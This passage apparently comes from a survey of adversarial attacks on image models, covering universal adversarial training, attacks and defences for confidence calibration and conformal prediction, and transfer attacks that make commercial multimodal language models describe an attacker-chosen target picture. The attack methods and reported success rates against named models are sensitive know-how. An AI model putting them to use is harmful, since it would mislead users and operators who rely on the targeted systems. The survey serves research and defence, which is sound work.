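minimise over θ [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the average of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

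Computing a new universal perturbation after every update of the network would take far too long. Universal adversarial training instead keeps one perturbation throughout training and alternates between improving the network and improving the perturbation. This takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training.

The method also works on ImageNet at 10/255. An ordinary AlexNet had 56.4% accuracy on clean pictures and 3.9% under a universal attack. Universal training lowered clean accuracy to 49.5% but raised accuracy under attack to 42.0%. A faster version uses the same gradient computation to update both the network and the perturbation. It adds almost no training time, but its accuracy under attack was only 28.3%.

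Shared adversarial training lies between the two approaches. Mummadi and colleagues divide each batch into groups and compute one perturbation per group. With groups of one, this is ordinary adversarial training, and larger groups bring it closer to training against universal perturbations. They measured how large a universal perturbation had to be to make a CIFAR-10 network wrong on 75% of pictures. For an ordinary network with 93.25% clean accuracy, the size was 14.9 brightness steps. Training with groups of 64 raised it to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, and to 44.1, which is plainly visible, when clean accuracy was allowed to drop to 90%.

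This robustness does not fully carry over to attacks on single pictures. Mummadi and colleagues compared two networks that label every pixel of a street scene and have similar accuracy on clean pictures. To force a chosen labelling of the scene, their universal attack needed 111.7 brightness steps against the network with shared training and 62.5 against the one with ordinary adversarial training. The network with shared training was less robust to perturbations made for single pictures, which needed 5.9 steps against it and 11 against the other network.

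Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, defend a trained network by repairing it instead of training a new one. They measured the entropy of the network's hidden layers, which is low when a few units dominate and high when many contribute. Targeted universal perturbations lowered the entropy sharply in the deep layers, towards the level that the perturbation produces alone, which is consistent with the idea that the perturbation dominates the picture. The repair alters clean pictures so that they produce unusually low entropy, then trains the network to label them correctly. It needs at most 5% of the training data and no universal perturbations.

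Across seven networks, the repair cut the average targeted success rate from 79.4% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. It raised accuracy on perturbed pictures from 12.6% to 69.3%. Results varied by network. The repaired VGG-19 gave the attacker's label to just 7.7% of perturbed pictures but classified only 43.1% correctly, so blocking the attacker's label does not always restore the right one. The hardest test for such a repair is a new attack computed on the repaired network by someone who knows how the repair works.

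## Changing confidence without changing the label, 2021 to 2026

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues ranked confidence reduction as the easiest of four attack goals, but researchers tested it on deep networks last. This may be because a wrong label is an error in any application, while a change in confidence does harm only if somebody acts on the confidence.

Many systems act on a model's confidence. Obadinma and colleagues describe a tool that helps radiologists by tagging chest X-rays as normal when its confidence is high. An attacker can lower the confidence of such a tool's correct predictions, which gives doctors more cases to check by hand, or raise the confidence of its wrong ones, which lets errors through unchecked. Neither attack changes accuracy, so an operator who monitors only accuracy won't notice. If the operator also monitors calibration, an attacker could worsen the calibration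 figures on purpose so that the operator takes a sound model out of service, as Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*.

### Calibration error and risk-coverage curves

A classifier's confidence scores may be too high or too low, or they may rank errors above correct answers.

The usual measure of the numbers is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there, and averages the gaps:

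calibration error = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m.

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a model's confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. Suppose a user accepts only the most confident predictions and rejects the rest. Coverage is the share accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. The curve plots risk against coverage, and the area under it is the average risk over all levels of coverage. If the ranking is good, risk stays near zero until coverage is high.

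A classifier makes ten predictions, of which eight are right. It gives a confidence of 0.95 to six of the right predictions and 0.6 to the other four, two of which are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.07. The table compares this case with two possible attacks that don't change any labels.

| | Six right | Two right | Two wrong | Calibration error | Risk at 60% coverage |
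|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0% |
| All confidences lowered by 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0% |
| Order reversed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 33% |

Lowering every confidence equally ruins the calibration but keeps the predictions in the same order, so a user who accepts the six most confident predictions still gets no errors. But a user with a fixed threshold of 0.9 would reject every prediction. Reversing the order damages both measures.

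### Making a classifier surest of its mistakes

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked the order. Their method, called ACE, needs the picture's true label and the gradient of the classifier's confidence. It works as follows:

1. If the prediction is right, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it.
2. If the label stays the same, stop.
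3. If the label changes, halve ε and try again from the original picture, up to 15 times. If no step size works, leave the picture alone.

A small change can do this to the 100-pixel classifier. It correctly labels the first picture A with a confidence of 0.79 and labels the third B with a confidence of 0.68. Suppose that B is wrong this time. Adding −0.005s to each picture lowers the confidence in the first picture's label to 0.70 and raises the confidence in the third's to 0.77, so the wrong label now has the higher confidence. This change is one third the size of the smallest that would alter the first picture's label.

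Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 pictures of the ImageNet validation set. In the black-box tests, they computed the gradient on ten ResNet-50 networks and used the victim only to check the label. The table gives the average risk, in percent, over all levels of coverage for two victims. EfficientNet-B0 is a small convolutional network.

| Attack | ε | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
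| None | 0 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| White-box | 0.00005 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| White-box | 0.0005 | 29.2 | 26.9 |
| White-box | 0.005 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Black-box | 0.0005 | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Black-box | 0.005 | 18.5 | 43.7 |
| Black-box | 0.05 | 30.1 | 45.7 |

EfficientNet-B0's accuracy was 77.67% throughout, so random confidence would give a risk of about 22.3% at every level of coverage, and the same average. The white-box attack with a budget of 0.0005 therefore already made the model's confidence worse than random. That budget is an eighth of a brightness step, so rounding would remove the change if the attacker saved the picture as an ordinary image file. The budget of 0.005 is slightly more than one step.

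At 0.005 the white-box attack did nearly as much damage as possible. If a share e of all predictions is wrong, the damage is greatest when the errors have the highest confidence. The risk is then 100% up to a coverage of e, and e divided by the coverage after that, which gives an average of e × (1 + ln(1/e)). For EfficientNet-B0 this is 55.8%, and the attack reached 55.3%. Almost all of the fifth of its predictions with the highest confidence would have been wrong.

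The attack also worked on other ways of estimating confidence. Averaging the outputs of several networks helped against the smallest perturbations. At a white-box budget of 0.0005, the average risk was 26.9% for one ResNet-50 network and 13.4% for an ensemble of ten, but the ensemble's risk rose to 51.1% at a budget of 0.005. SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide which inputs to reject, was also vulnerable. In a version built on VGG-16 and tested on CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error rate among accepted pictures from 0.67% to 8.29%.

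ACE's main weakness is that the attacker has to know which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to guess the true labels. They also note that some attackers don't care whether the predictions are correct. Someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

Emde and colleagues found that attackers can damage calibration most when they know the true labels, but can still do a lot of harm without them. They attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255 and kept every predicted label the same. When the attack lowered the probability of the true label, the calibration error rose from 3.7% to 47.2%. This attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and tends to raise it in wrong ones, because the probability taken from the true label goes to other classes. When the attack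 lowered the probability of the predicted label, which does not require knowing the true label, the calibration error rose to 25.2%.

### Four attacks on calibration

Obadinma and colleagues attacked the numbers, using four variants:

- The underconfidence attack shrinks the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up.
- The overconfidence attack raises the probability of the predicted class towards 1.
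- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones.
- The random confidence attack draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each picture, where K is the number of classes, and moves the confidence towards it.

Only the maximum miscalibration attack needs true labels. The random attack usually does less damage, but its results look more natural because the confidences don't all move the same way.

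The black-box versions adapt Square Attack and require each change to preserve the label. The white-box versions adapt projected gradient descent, whose steps are often large enough to change the label. To prevent this, the underconfidence version randomly discards 95% of each update, and the overconfidence version discards 20%.

A short calculation gives the most damage that any such attack can do. The gap in a bin is never larger than the average gap between confidence and correctness for the individual predictions in it, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong prediction contributes at most 1, when its confidence is 1. The confidence of a right prediction can't fall below 1/K, because the predicted class has the highest of K probabilities that add up to 1, so it contributes at most 1 − 1/K. If the classifier's accuracy is q, the calibration error is at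 most

q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

A perfect maximum miscalibration attack would reach this limit by putting all the correct predictions in a bin with confidence 1/K and all the wrong ones in a bin with confidence 1.

The table shows the results of the black-box attacks on a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The perturbation budget was 0.05, about 13 brightness steps, and each attack ran for at most 1,000 iterations on 500 pictures.

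| Attack | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.05 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.47 | 0.54 | 74 |
| Overconfidence | 1.00 | 0.12 | 16 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.50 | 0.61 | 73 |
| Random confidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 69 |

An overconfidence attack raises the calibration error of an accurate classifier only slightly. Even if every confidence reaches 1, the calibration error only equals the error rate, here about 0.12. It could still be the more dangerous attack when a person reviews only low-confidence predictions, because it hides errors from the reviewer.

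For this classifier the theoretical limit is 1 − 0.881/100, or 0.99, well above the 0.61 that the strongest attack reached. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of iterations, but their stopping rule probably matters too. The underconfidence attack stops once the predicted class leads the runner-up by less than 0.01, so a near tie between two classes is enough to end it. In the 100-pixel classifier, it would stop once A and B nearly tie, after a quarter of the change needed to make all three classes equally likely. If every right prediction on CIFAR-100 stopped at a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one reached 1, the calibration error would be 0.56, not far from the measured 0.61.

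Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, use a loss that does not stop at a two-way tie. Their attack minimises

−log p_y + λ × (average of −log pₖ over all K classes)

where p_y is the probability of the true label. The first term keeps the prediction correct, and the second pulls all the probabilities towards 1/K. The minimum is at p_y = (1 + λ/K)/(1 + λ). With λ = 5 and ten classes, the true label gets 0.25 and every other class gets 0.083. In one example with a budget of 0.03, a ResNet-50 still recognised a photograph of a Samoyed dog, but its confidence fell from 40.1% to 2.3%. Because the attack aims for the true label, it can even correct a mistake. A VGG-19 network had labelled a mosque "water tower" with 67.2% confidence, and after the attack it gave the correct label with a confidence of 4.7%.

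### Lowering confidence takes fewer queries than raising it

Obadinma and colleagues compared how many queries it took to lower and to raise a model's confidence on pictures that started with nearly the same confidence. From around 90% on CIFAR-100, it took an average of 8.5 queries to lower a ResNet-50's confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it as much. From around 80%, the averages were 6.5 and 9.8. The difference was much larger for a vision transformer, where lowering confidence from 90% took 20 queries and raising it took 884.

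The softmax formula explains part of this. To change a confidence p, the attacker has to change the predicted class's logit relative to the others, and log(p/(1 − p)) measures how far that logit is ahead of the others combined. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.8 changes this quantity by 0.81. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99, about where the upward attack ended, changes the quantity by 2.4, three times as much. From a starting confidence of 0.8, the change is 0.54 for a drop to 0.7 and 0.81 for a rise to 0.9, a ratio of 1.5, which is also the ratio between the ResNet's query counts. The transformer's much larger difference must have another cause as well.

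Perturbations that lower one network's confidence transfer only partly to other networks. Obadinma and colleagues computed underconfidence perturbations on a vision transformer and tested them on a ResNet-50, whose mean confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.73 with the white-box attack and to 0.78 with the black-box attack. Cheng and colleagues found much less transfer between three convolutional networks. Perturbations computed on a ResNet-18 left that network's mean confidence 0.69 below its accuracy. When they tested perturbations on a different network from the one used to compute them, confidence and accuracy stayed within 0.07 of each other for every pair they tried.

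### Detecting the attacks

Some defenders try to detect perturbed inputs before acting on the prediction. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors that look for unusual patterns in a network's internal features or in the picture's frequencies. They measured how often a detector rated an attacked picture as more suspicious than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

On CIFAR-100, the three detectors scored 90.1%, 99.8% and 100% against the ordinary Square Attack, which changes labels, but 54.2%, 90.2% and 70.5% against the underconfidence version. This version leaves out the vertical stripes that Square Attack normally starts with, because they tend to change the label. Stripes across the whole picture are probably easy to detect, so some of the drop may come from leaving them out rather than from the change of goal.

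The same detectors still worked on pictures of traffic signs, where they scored 88.8%, 94.6% and 94.8% against the white-box underconfidence attack, compared with 95.7% to 100% against ordinary projected gradient descent.

### Defences and what they repair

The next table gives results for several defences on CIFAR-100 under the black-box maximum miscalibration attack. All used a ResNet-50 except the leaderboard model, a larger network that ranked first on RobustBench for this dataset.

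| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Adversarial training | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Leaderboard model | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Misleading the search | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Compression scaling | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

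Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfident networks, divides all logits by one constant chosen on clean images. The constant stays the same under attack, so the method gave no protection. The leaderboard model changed least, but it was already poorly calibrated and lost much of its clean accuracy.

The two defences with the lowest calibration error after the attack both alter the network's outputs without changing the network itself. One, published by Chen and colleagues in 2022, adjusts the logits so that an attacker who relies on them searches in the wrong direction. This resembles the defences that hid the gradient. The table shows how well it resists a black-box attack, but an attacker with the network's parameters could compute the original logits and use those instead.

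Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling, a defence that squeezes all confidences into roughly the top fifth or quarter of the scale. It relies on the classifier being accurate, so that low confidence usually signals an attack. A classifier that is right 88% of the time and always reports a confidence near 0.9 will have a small calibration error whatever the attacker does. The squeezing is meant to keep predictions in the same order of confidence, and Obadinma and colleagues expect errors to stay mostly at the bottom because raising confidence is slow. But an attack like ACE puts the errors at the top, and the defence would leave them there, so it would not help a user who accepts only the most confident predictions.

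Adversarial training has mixed effects. Emde and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and the worst of their four attacks at 2/255 raised its calibration error from 9.0% to 13.5%. The ordinary network's error had risen from 3.7% to 47.2%. One attack that raised the trained network's confidence lowered its calibration error to 0.9%, because the network had been underconfident.

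Galil and El-Yaniv obtained less protection from an EfficientNet-B0 trained partly on adversarial examples. At a white-box budget of 0.0005, its average risk was 14.5%, half that of the ordinary network, but at 0.005 it was 57.0%, slightly higher than the ordinary network's. They suggest that adversarial training uses perturbations large enough to cross a decision boundary, so it does not prepare a network for smaller ones that don't cross it.

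### Training for reliable confidence

Some forms of adversarial training teach a network to report low confidence on any perturbed picture, so that users can reject such pictures. This guards against confident errors but helps an attacker who wants low confidence. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, two networks trained this way were more sensitive to the inverse attack than one trained with ordinary adversarial training.

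Their remedy, inverse adversarial training, adds pictures that the network labels correctly but with too little confidence, and trains it to be more confident about them. Adding this to ordinary adversarial training left robust accuracy about the same and improved calibration under the inverse attack. The evidence is preliminary because the paper is a draft, and the tables meant to compare the method with the attack by Obadinma and colleagues are empty.

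*Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, by Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), examines the ordering of predictions by confidence. The paper compares many kinds of adversarial training on the same networks, using both attacked and clean images. Several raised robust accuracy but made the ordering worse, so more of the remaining errors had high confidence. A leaderboard that reports only robust accuracy would rank such a network higher, even though it might be worse for a user who rejects low-confidence predictions.

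Sournac and colleagues propose a network that outputs an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives α₁, …, α_K, and dividing each α by their total gives the class probabilities. Evidence of (1, 0, 0) and evidence of (19, 9, 9) both give probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but the second has much more evidence in total. During training, an attack is used to find the perturbation that changes the logarithms of the α values most, and the training penalises that change. If no logarithm changes by more than ρ, each probability stays within a factor of exp(2ρ) of its original value. For ρ = 0.1, each probability changes by at most about 22%.

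This limits how far both the label and the confidence can drift, whereas ordinary adversarial training mainly protects the label. It does not guarantee protection against attack, because the training only encourages a small ρ and a stronger search might still find a larger one. In tests on CIFAR-10, the method gave a better combination of robust accuracy and ordering than earlier kinds of adversarial training.

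### Certificates for confidence

Randomised smoothing can prove that no perturbation within a given L2 radius changes a prediction. Later work extended it to prove that the confidence stays between a lower and an upper limit. Emde and colleagues use these limits to bound the damage to a whole set of predictions.

The worst case is simple to calculate for the Brier score, here the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a right prediction, 0 for a wrong one). The score is worst when confidence is at its lower limit for right predictions and its upper limit for wrong ones. If a right prediction has limits of 0.7 and 0.9 and a wrong one has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, no attack within the radius can raise the score above the average of 0.3² and 0.6², or 0.225.

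Calibration error is harder to bound because errors can cancel within a bin. If a right and a wrong prediction both have a confidence of 0.5, their bin has an accuracy of 0.5 and no calibration error. The attacker would cause more error by moving them into different bins, so finding the worst case means choosing both a bin and a confidence for every prediction. Emde and colleagues search for the worst combination with an approximate solver, which may miss a worse one, so the result is only an estimate. The argument behind 1 − q/K gives a cruder bound that is certain. The calibration error can't exceed the average worst gap for individual predictions, which is (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45 for the two above.

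Emde and colleagues also trained smoothed networks on perturbations chosen to damage calibration. On CIFAR-10, they compared networks with nearly the best certified accuracy at each radius. At an L2 radius of 1, the estimated worst calibration error was 47.1%, down from 56.4% with ordinary adversarial training. At a radius of 0.05, it fell only from 10.9% to 10.0%, and on ImageNet the improvement was one or two points. Even after this training, the estimated error at a radius of 1 is so high that a user could learn very little from the network's confidence.

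### Making prediction sets larger

Some classifiers return a set of labels that should contain the true one, instead of a single label with a confidence. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the true label with a stated probability, such as 90%. The defender takes some labelled pictures not used in training, called the calibration set, and records the score the classifier gives to the true class of each. For a 90% guarantee with 99 such pictures, the threshold is the 90th highest score. The set for a new picture contains every class that scores at least this threshold. A bad classifier produces larger sets, but the guarantee holds for any classifier as long as the new pictures come from the same source as the calibration set.

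An attacker can therefore make the output less useful without changing the top label. Suppose the threshold in the 100-pixel classifier is 2. The first picture's logits of (3, 1.5, 0) give the set {A}. Adding −0.01s to the picture changes the logits to (2.5, 2, 0), and the set becomes {A, B}, although A still has the highest score.

Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack to enlarge the sets. It maximises

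Σₖ σ((zₖ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ))/T)

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, y is the true label and T sets how sharp the rise is. The sum roughly counts the classes that score at least as high as the true one. The attacker needs the true label but not the defender's threshold. Nothing in the formula keeps the top label fixed, so the attack may also cause ordinary errors.

With a budget of 8/255, the attack increased the average set size on CIFAR-100 from 8.8 labels to 32.3 for a network with a common form of adversarial training. Ordinary projected gradient descent, which is designed only to cause errors, increased it to 32.0. Bao and colleagues also trained a network against their own attack. This helped little on CIFAR-100, where the average set still grew from 8.4 labels to 32.1, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the average set size under the attack from 4.0 labels to 3.1.

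The sets still contained the true label about 90% of the time because Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration pictures as well as the test pictures. The defender could therefore adjust the threshold to suit the attack. If the defender calibrates on clean pictures instead, the guarantee no longer applies once the attack begins, and the attacker can try to push the true label out of the set.

### False uncertainty from the model's owner

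In all these attacks, an outsider alters the input to an honestly trained model. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, considers a model owner who trains the model to report falsely low confidence on certain inputs while keeping its accuracy high. A lender, for example, could train its model to report low confidence for applicants it would rather not serve, then turn them away, citing the model's uncertainty. This is not an evasion attack, because nobody changes the input.

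The two problems also need different checks. Rabanser's defence combines a calibration audit with a cryptographic proof that the owner used the audited model. The audit can reveal that the model is right far more often than its confidence suggests for one group of people, if the audit data include enough of that group. It would not detect an evasion attack on an honest model, because the false confidence appears only on inputs the attacker has altered.

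## Attacks on models that describe images in words, 2023 to 2026

The image attacks described so far target models that choose from a fixed list of labels. Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, answer in sentences, so the attacker has no list of wrong labels and no decision boundary to cross. Instead, the attacker can try to spoil the description (an untargeted attack) or make the model describe something the attacker chose (a targeted attack).

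*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both untargeted and targeted attacks. The open model LLaVA described one photograph as "a river with mountains in the background", but after an untargeted attack it described a book cover. Under a targeted attack aimed at "a great white shark flying over a bridge", BLIP-2 described a city at dusk as "a photo of a shark flying over a city". Most people would count that as a success, although the bridge is missing. Published success rates depend heavily on how closely an answer must match the target.

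### CLIP, a shared space for pictures and text

Most of these attacks rely on CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has two networks that are trained together. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. The training data are pictures from the web and their accompanying text. Training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own text and away from those of other texts.

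If sⱼₖ is the similarity between picture j and text k in a training batch, the loss for picture j is

−log [ exp(sⱼⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sⱼₖ/τ) ]

This is the usual classification loss, with the texts in the batch as the classes and s/τ as the logits. The model learns τ, which sets how much a small difference in similarity matters. CLIP adds the same loss with the roles reversed, so the model also has to match each text to its own picture.

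A trained CLIP model can classify pictures without further training. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model chooses the sentence most similar to the picture. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the dog sentence and 0.25 to the cat sentence. Dividing by τ gives logits of 30 and 25, so "dog" is exp(5), or about 148, times as probable as "cat". A perturbation that shifts the similarities to 0.27 and 0.28 makes "cat" about 2.7 times as probable as "dog".

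Many multimodal language models process pictures with a CLIP image encoder and pass its output to the language model, often through a small connecting network. The language model has no other information about the picture, so it tends to repeat the encoder's mistakes.

### Moving a picture's embedding

An attacker can therefore aim at the embedding instead of the answer. Let E be the image encoder and T the text encoder. For a universal perturbation, Huang and colleagues write the untargeted goal as

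minimise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε the average similarity of E(x + δ) and E(x)

and the targeted goal, for a chosen sentence t, as

maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε the average similarity of E(x + δ) and T(t)

The average is over many pictures x. An image-specific attack uses the same goals with a single picture. The target can also be another picture, whose embedding then replaces T(t). Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, extend the untargeted goal by also pushing the picture away from its matching caption. They also attack the text by looking for single words that distort the meaning of many captions when substituted into them.

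These formulas don't include the user's question or the language model's answer, so one perturbation can affect several tasks. They may also help explain why perturbations computed on open encoders work on closed commercial models. Companies rarely publish these models' encoders, but encoders trained on similar web data probably respond to similar features. Ilyas and colleagues gave much the same explanation for why perturbations transfer between classifiers.

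### One perturbation across data, models and tasks

X-Transfer tests how widely a single perturbation transfers. Huang and colleagues computed it on ImageNet pictures with an L∞ budget of 12/255, using collections of 16, 32 or 64 open CLIP encoders as surrogates. Each step of the search uses only some of the encoders, mainly those that the current perturbation fools least. Choosing them at random worked almost as well, with a success rate of 66.9% for 16 surrogates, compared with 69.2% for the full method.

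Untargeted success here means the relative loss of performance, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. Over eight image datasets and nine encoders outside the surrogate set, average success was 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with 16 and 75.6% with 64. The best earlier perturbation scored 51.6%. Computing the perturbation on a different photo dataset made little difference, which suggests that transfer depends mainly on the choice of encoders.

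The targeted version produced one perturbation for each of ten sentences. Huang and colleagues tested it by adding the target sentence to the list of classes and checking whether the encoder chose it. With 64 surrogates, the encoders chose the target for 57.2% of ImageNet pictures. By contrast, targeted universal perturbations rarely transferred between the older classifiers. X-Transfer had a slightly larger budget and far more surrogates than those attacks, and the models it attacked were all trained in a similar way.

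The same perturbations changed the answers of complete language models. The table gives results for captions of photographs from the COCO collection, with 64 surrogates. The two middle columns show the percentage loss in a score that compares the model's captions with captions written by people. The last column shows how much of the target's wording the captions contain, where 100 is an exact match.

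| Model | Image encoder | Loss, untargeted | Loss, targeted | Overlap with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3 | 70.7 | 17.8 |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6 | 45.9 | 14.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6 | 40.2 | 11.3 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1 | 52.2 | 15.2 |

On three of the four models, perturbations meant to produce a particular sentence damaged the captions more than the perturbation designed only to damage them. In AutoAttack, targeted searches also help find untargeted errors. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 share an encoder but differ widely, so the parts after the encoder also affect how much the answer is damaged.

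Dominant labels appear here too, though less consistently than in older classifiers. Under the untargeted perturbation, one CLIP encoder labelled 99.2% of CIFAR-100 pictures "ray", but its most common label on ImageNet, "jay", applied to only 18.0% of pictures. To people, the perturbations look like buildings mixed with nonsense text. The encoder often associated the perturbations with cheese when the classes were foods or places.

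### Image-specific attacks on commercial models

Image-specific attacks on commercial models are usually designed to make the model describe an unrelated target picture instead of the source picture it is given. The attacker computes a perturbation that makes open encoders give the source nearly the same embedding as the target. Testers then ask the commercial model to describe both the altered source and the target. Another language model, the judge, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1.

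*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) each present a new attack, tested on 1,000 pairs of pictures. Both attacks match parts of the two pictures as well as their overall embeddings. Both papers use an L∞ budget of 16/255 and the same five kinds of open surrogate, and count a similarity of about 0.5 or more as success. The table gives success rates in percent.

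| Family | Wang and colleagues | Jia and colleagues, main test | Jia and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o: 92.5; GPT-5.4: 60.8 | GPT-5.4: 67.2; GPT-5.5: 69.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 55.7; Terra: 59.6; Sol: 61.4 |
| Gemini | 2.5: 81.3; 3.1: 70.2 | 3.1 Flash-Lite: 78.9; 3.5 Flash: 77.6 | 3.7 Flash: 81.2 |
| Claude | 4.6: 69.2; 4.7: 76.5 | Sonnet 4.6: 74.4; Opus 4.8: 82.2 | Opus 5: 75.6 |

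The attack's success rate averaged 66.7% across the five models in the last column. The strongest earlier attack averaged 45.2% on the same models and pictures.

The GPT models became harder to attack after GPT-4o, but the other two families show no steady trend. Claude 4.7 was easier to attack than Claude 4.6 under all but two of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested, and those two almost never worked on any commercial model. Comparisons within a family are also imprecise because the models differ in size and product tier as well as generation.

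Attacks improved quickly over the same period. On GPT-5.4, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 23.0% and 27.6% for two methods from 2025, 38.3% for one from early 2026, and 60.8% for their own. A low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a robust model, as with the early tests of defences for classifiers.

These attacks must be run from scratch for each picture. The method by Wang and colleagues took about 109 seconds per picture on an A100, a processor common in AI research. FOA, an earlier attack by Jia and colleagues, took 245 seconds.

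### One perturbation for each target

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, removed the need to start again. They looked for a single perturbation that makes unknown commercial models describe almost any picture as if it were a chosen target picture. This combines a universal perturbation with a chosen target and transfer to closed models:

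minimise over ‖δ‖ ≤ 16/255 the average difference between f(x + δ) and f(x_target)

Here f(x) is the model's description of picture x, and the average is over pictures and models. As in the other attacks, the search itself compares embeddings from open encoders.

The search for a universal perturbation easily becomes unstable because the gradient changes a lot from step to step. Each step of earlier attacks compares a random crop of the source picture with a random crop of the target, and a universal attack also picks the source picture at random. Lu and colleagues averaged over several crops of the target, which divides the variance caused by the choice of crop by the number of crops. They also gave more weight to parts of the source that could plausibly match the target, and started from a perturbation prepared on many other targets.

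For each of 100 target pictures, they computed a perturbation from 20 source pictures and tested it on 30 others. The table gives success rates in percent, first on the pictures used to compute the perturbation and then on new ones. The universal baseline adapts earlier universal attacks to the same goal.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOA, image-specific | 93.0 → 3.3 | 85.4 → 3.1 | 18.0 → 2.6 |
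| Universal baseline | 66.7 → 38.0 | 61.3 → 36.8 | 13.8 → 8.7 |
| Lu and colleagues | 85.5 → 61.7 | 75.5 → 56.7 | 25.0 → 15.9 |

FOA was the strongest attack on GPT-4o when it computed a perturbation for each picture, but those perturbations almost never worked on other pictures. The universal attack scored 7.5 points lower than FOA on the pictures used to compute its perturbation, but it kept most of its success on new pictures.

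The number of source pictures makes a large difference. These are the results of the attack by Lu and colleagues on GPT-4o:

| Source pictures | Success on those pictures | Success on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 42.3% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 61.7% |

With two pictures, the perturbation can exploit details in those pictures, but with 20 it has to rely on something that works against many backgrounds. Success on new pictures was still rising at 20, so a larger set might do better. The prepared starting point also helped, since success on new pictures was 52.0% without it.

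Claude was by far the hardest of the three models to attack in this study, but later studies found no such advantage. FOA had a success rate of only 18.0% on the Claude model that Lu and colleagues tested. Jia and colleagues measured success rates of 47.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58.1% on Claude Opus 4.8 for the same attack, even with a stricter definition of success. The later tests may have used better surrogates for Claude, so they don't prove that Claude itself became less robust.

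### What counts as success

Lu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the judge rates the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.3. The other two studies use a threshold of 0.5, which Jia and colleagues interpret as sharing the target's main subject.

Lu and colleagues report that FOA succeeded against GPT-4o on 93.0% of the pictures it was computed for, while Wang and colleagues report 71.2%. Most of this difference probably comes from the choice of threshold, because the average similarity was almost the same in both studies (0.57 and 0.56), although they used different pictures.

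The published averages also limit how well the universal attack could do at the stricter threshold. On new pictures, 61.7% of GPT-4o's descriptions scored above 0.3, and the average over all descriptions was 0.27. If a share p scored at least 0.5, then

0.5p + 0.3(0.617 − p) ≤ 0.27

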